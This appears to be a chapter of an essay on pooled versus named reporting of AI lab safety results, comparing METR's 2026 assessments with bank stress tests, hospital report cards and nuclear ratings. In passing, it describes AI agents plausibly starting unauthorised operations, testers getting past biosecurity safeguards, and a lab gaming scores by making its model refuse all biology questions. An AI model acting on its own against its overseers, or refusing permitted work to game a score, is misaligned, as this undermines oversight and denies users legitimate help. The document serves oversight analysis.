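METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the closest thing the AI industry has to pooled disclosure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR prepared a private report for each company, asked each one which non-public facts it could release, and then wrote one public report covering all four. METR's *Progress Report* of late 2025 had already proposed combining company-level assessments into industry-wide ones.

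The assessment covered a fixed period, from February 16 to March 16, rather than a particular product launch. In its 2026 *Progress Report*, METR argues that repeating such company-level assessments is a more promising way to assess misalignment risks than examining a single model when it goes on sale. Repeated assessments also give a lab less freedom to choose which model the assessors see, which removes one easy way to inflate a result.

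A company received a draft a week before publication and could influence the text but not block its release. It could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR told readers about a cut only when it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it lost some interesting supporting detail this way without telling readers at the time.

A company could also have left the project without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. If the lab that scored 53 had left the earlier four-lab index before publication, the average would have risen from 70 to 75.7, and readers wouldn't have known that a fourth lab was involved. Nothing indicates that a company left METR's project, but because one could have, readers can't treat the four participants as a complete group.

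METR deliberately made it difficult to compare the companies' capabilities or safety, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. In the model, the publisher combines the results mechanically, but in practice it may also soften them to keep companies contributing.

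*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the process from inside METR. Each question to the companies needed an obvious link to misalignment risk, so METR couldn't ask open-ended questions such as how a company trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up once a wider range of experts could join the discussion.

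Those reviews gave the companies an easy way to make themselves look good, though METR's direct access to the models would have made outright false claims riskier. Because METR saw each company's evidence separately, it could in principle catch exaggerated claims that readers of a pooled report couldn't.

Pooled statements can reveal individual answers. Cotra reports that all four companies said they didn't use architectures that let models reason in a form other than English. Since the answer was unanimous, readers know what each company said. If only three had said so, reporting that "most" did would not have identified the fourth.

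METR's main conclusion is also a judgement about the group rather than an average. It found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. In the model, each of four labs has a quarter of the weight in an index, but a verbal conclusion like this may depend mostly on the most worrying company. A lab that expected to be that company would then have a stronger reason to present its results well than under equal weighting, and the other labs would have a weaker one.

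### A move back to named reports

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second industry-wide report had appeared as of November 20. At that point METR listed only two risk assessment exercises, one covering February to March and one covering August to October. The second appears to be *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covers a single named company.

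METR and Anthropic have tried several sets of rules for publication:

| Publication | What a company could remove | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled report on four companies, May | Its own non-public information, or itself | Only cuts that METR judged highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | Any part, or the whole review | Anthropic removed nothing |
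| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, relying only on Anthropic's internal risk report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. A right of veto therefore doesn't always lead to cuts, though readers can't tell how many reviews companies have vetoed entirely.

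For the November assessment, METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers of a named report can attribute such gaps to one company, while readers of a pooled report might not know whose evidence was missing.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. A pooled index leaves out such details automatically, and a named report can leave them out too, but its readers then have to rely more on the assessor's judgement.

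The assessor, METR, isn't fully independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy. One co-author of the November report declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR's updated rules would require such a person to step aside. METR takes no money from the labs for this work, however.

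Outside evaluators' access has improved since. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Those at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level don't, and they get more information. METR, the only one at the top level, has six researchers with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require cuts only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

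Named reviews can also contradict a lab directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A pooled report that avoids comparisons can't easily include a disagreement with a single company.

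Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, has moved from a pooled report to a named one. This is weak evidence that pooled indexes break up, with the best lab leaving first, because it is a single case, the two reports asked different questions, and the named findings weren't especially flattering.

It also isn't obvious which findings a lab would want. The November assessment concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. This might impress investors as the company prepared to go public, but it might also alarm regulators. The unravelling argument assumes that everyone agrees on which results are better. If they don't, readers can't tell whether a lab that doesn't publish is hiding a high figure or a low one, or which way a lab would distort its figure.

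Later in November, OpenAI published its own report with richer data. According to Mother Jones, the report found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. A pooled figure for the two companies would have shown a moderate speed-up and described neither company well. But OpenAI studied itself, while METR studied Anthropic, so part of the difference may be due to who took the measurements.

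### Government reports

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes something between a named table and an index. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses tests of more than 30 models to describe how they have changed over time, and doesn't rank companies. In one comparison of two unnamed models released six months apart, expert testers needed about 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's.

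An average of those two times would have hidden the improvement. Individual results published without lab names show it. In the main model, they give labs no more reason to inflate their results than an average does if the labs have equal reputations, but they probably don't here.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, requires both named and pooled reporting. Developers must publish a safety framework and release a report with each new model under their own names. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of these incidents each year. No summary is due yet, so there is no evidence on how well the pooled reporting works.

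A good reason to pool incidents, even if test results carry names, is that labs may report incidents they would otherwise hide. Suppose readers would lower their estimate of a lab by 5 points if they knew it had had an incident, but would lower their estimate of each lab by half a point if they knew only that one of ten equally suspect labs had had one. A lab that expects to lose 2 points by hiding the incident, allowing for the chance that the state finds out, would hide it from a public list but report it for a pooled summary.

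The summary also weakens a lab's incentive to prevent incidents, since nine tenths of the reputational damage from an incident falls on the other labs. Anonymity does not protect a lab whose incident is already well known. Fines under the law can reach $1 million per violation, which may be too little to make a large lab report an incident known only to its staff.

### Bank stress tests

In 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators estimated how much each of the country's 19 largest bank holding companies would lose in a deeper recession, and published the results of this stress test bank by bank. Ten of the banks needed to raise a total of about $75 billion. When the Federal Reserve ran a similar test in 2011, it published a general account but no results for individual banks. In 2012 it named the banks again and reported that 15 of the 19 would stay above every minimum capital ratio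 even if they made their planned payments to shareholders.

Publishing the 2009 bank stress test results by name gave investors some new information. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) studied share prices around the announcement and found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Share prices fell further at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Customers of AI labs may likewise have a rough idea of which labs are safer but know less about the size of the differences.

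*Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) analyses when a regulator should publish information about individual banks. In the paper's model, banks depend on short-term loans that lenders can refuse to renew. Lenders who know nothing about individual banks treat them all as average. In normal times the average is good enough for every bank to keep its funding, and naming banks would only expose the weak ones. In a crisis the average is too low for lenders to renew, and naming banks lets the strong ones keep their funding.

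The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose customers leave any lab whose estimated safety is below 50, and tests have no noise or inflation. If two labs score 70 and 40, customers who see only the average of 55 stay with both, while those who see named results leave the lab that scored 40. If the labs score 60 and 30, customers who see only the average of 45 leave both, while those who see named results stay with the lab that scored 60.

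If a regulator names individual banks only in a crisis, lenders will take the naming as a sign that the regulator is worried. This gives the regulator a reason to withhold names just when they would help most. Bouvard and colleagues show that this can lead to too much secrecy and make a systemic crisis more likely. A publisher of AI safety results could avoid the problem by committing to either separate or pooled results before it knows the scores.

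The US record only partly fits this theory. As the theory would suggest, the Federal Reserve withheld individual banks' stress test results in 2011, after the worst of the crisis. But it went back to naming banks in 2012 and has kept doing so.

The comparison between banks and AI labs also has limits. Hiding a weak bank's result may protect the public because lenders who panic can destroy a sound bank, whereas a safety publisher usually wants customers to leave an unsafe lab. Bouvard and colleagues' model can help a publisher decide when to name labs, but it can't be used to predict how much labs would inflate their results, because in the model the regulator already has the information and banks can't inflate it.

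### Hospital report cards

Hospitals offer better evidence on how organisations game named results. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. A hospital can lower its death rate by improving care, but also by turning away patients who are likely to die.

Suppose a hospital treats 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. Its overall death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away half of the very sick patients, its rate falls to 2.9%, although no patient has received better care. States adjust published rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things the formula leaves out.

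In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this behaviour in national records from 1987 to 1994 on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with changes in states that had none. They measured how sick patients already were by their hospital care in the year before admission.

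The key step was to compare bypass patients with everyone who had a heart attack, since surgeons can select only the first group. If bypass patients become healthier while heart attack patients overall don't, surgeons are probably avoiding the sickest patients.

Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons operated more often after the report cards were introduced, but the extra operations went to healthier patients. Patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to them. Overall, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The economists concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

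Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the death rate, adjusted for how sick patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell less, from 3.52% to 2.78%, because hospitals recorded their patients as sicker than before. Some patients may really have been sicker, but Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled in two years, which suggests that hospitals had also changed how they filled in the forms.

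Recording patients as sicker is close to inflation by labs in the model, because it changes only the score. Turning patients away does direct harm, which the model leaves out. A lab could do something similar by training its AI model to refuse every question about biology. The AI model would score well on refusing dangerous requests but would be less useful to doctors and students. The lab could also keep an AI model with poor results for internal use, where customers wouldn't expect a system card.

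A state-wide average would have given hospitals far less reason to do either, because about 30 hospitals in New York performed the surgery and each one's results would have made up only about a thirtieth of the average. But an average would not have helped patients choose a hospital. The study doesn't show which loss would have been greater, because it compares named results with no published results, not with an average. It does show that publishers should expect named organisations to exploit any differences between cases that they fail to adjust for.

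### Nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry uses both named and pooled reports, for different readers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. Company heads learn how their plants compare, and the industry's shared insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. The public doesn't see the ratings but gets industry averages for measures such as unplanned shutdowns.

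*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that competitors might accept this because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. INPO can also be blunt in private, whereas a public rating might lead to lawsuits or political trouble. INPO is a working example of Tirole's remedy for collective reputations, in which the group polices its own members.

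The model gives a rough idea of how such an arrangement would affect two labs with ρ = 0.5. Suppose each point of the public's opinion of a lab is worth 1 to that lab, and each point of an insurer's opinion is worth 0.5.

| What each reader sees | Inflation per lab |
|---|---|
| Both see named results | 7.0 points |
| The public sees the average, the insurer sees names | 5.3 points |
| Both see only the average | 4.5 points |

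The mixed arrangement removes most of the inflation that an index would, and the insurer can still charge the less safe lab a higher premium, which preserves some of the incentive for real safety work. METR's pooled report had no equivalent to this premium. Each company received its own private report, but no insurer or regulator needed to act on it.

Private pressure wasn't always enough to make nuclear plants improve. Rees describes Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised privately for years. The company made major changes only after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission also publishes findings on each plant by name, so the industry has never relied on pooled public information alone.

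Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer at US nuclear plants since 1980, but the averages can't show how much of this is due to confidential ratings, because regulation, equipment and training also changed. Nuclear operators also had less to gain from looking better than each other, since many were the only electricity supplier in their area. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, so they would have more reason to leak a good confidential rating. They might also find it harder to persuade competition authorities that their top executives should meet to compare results.
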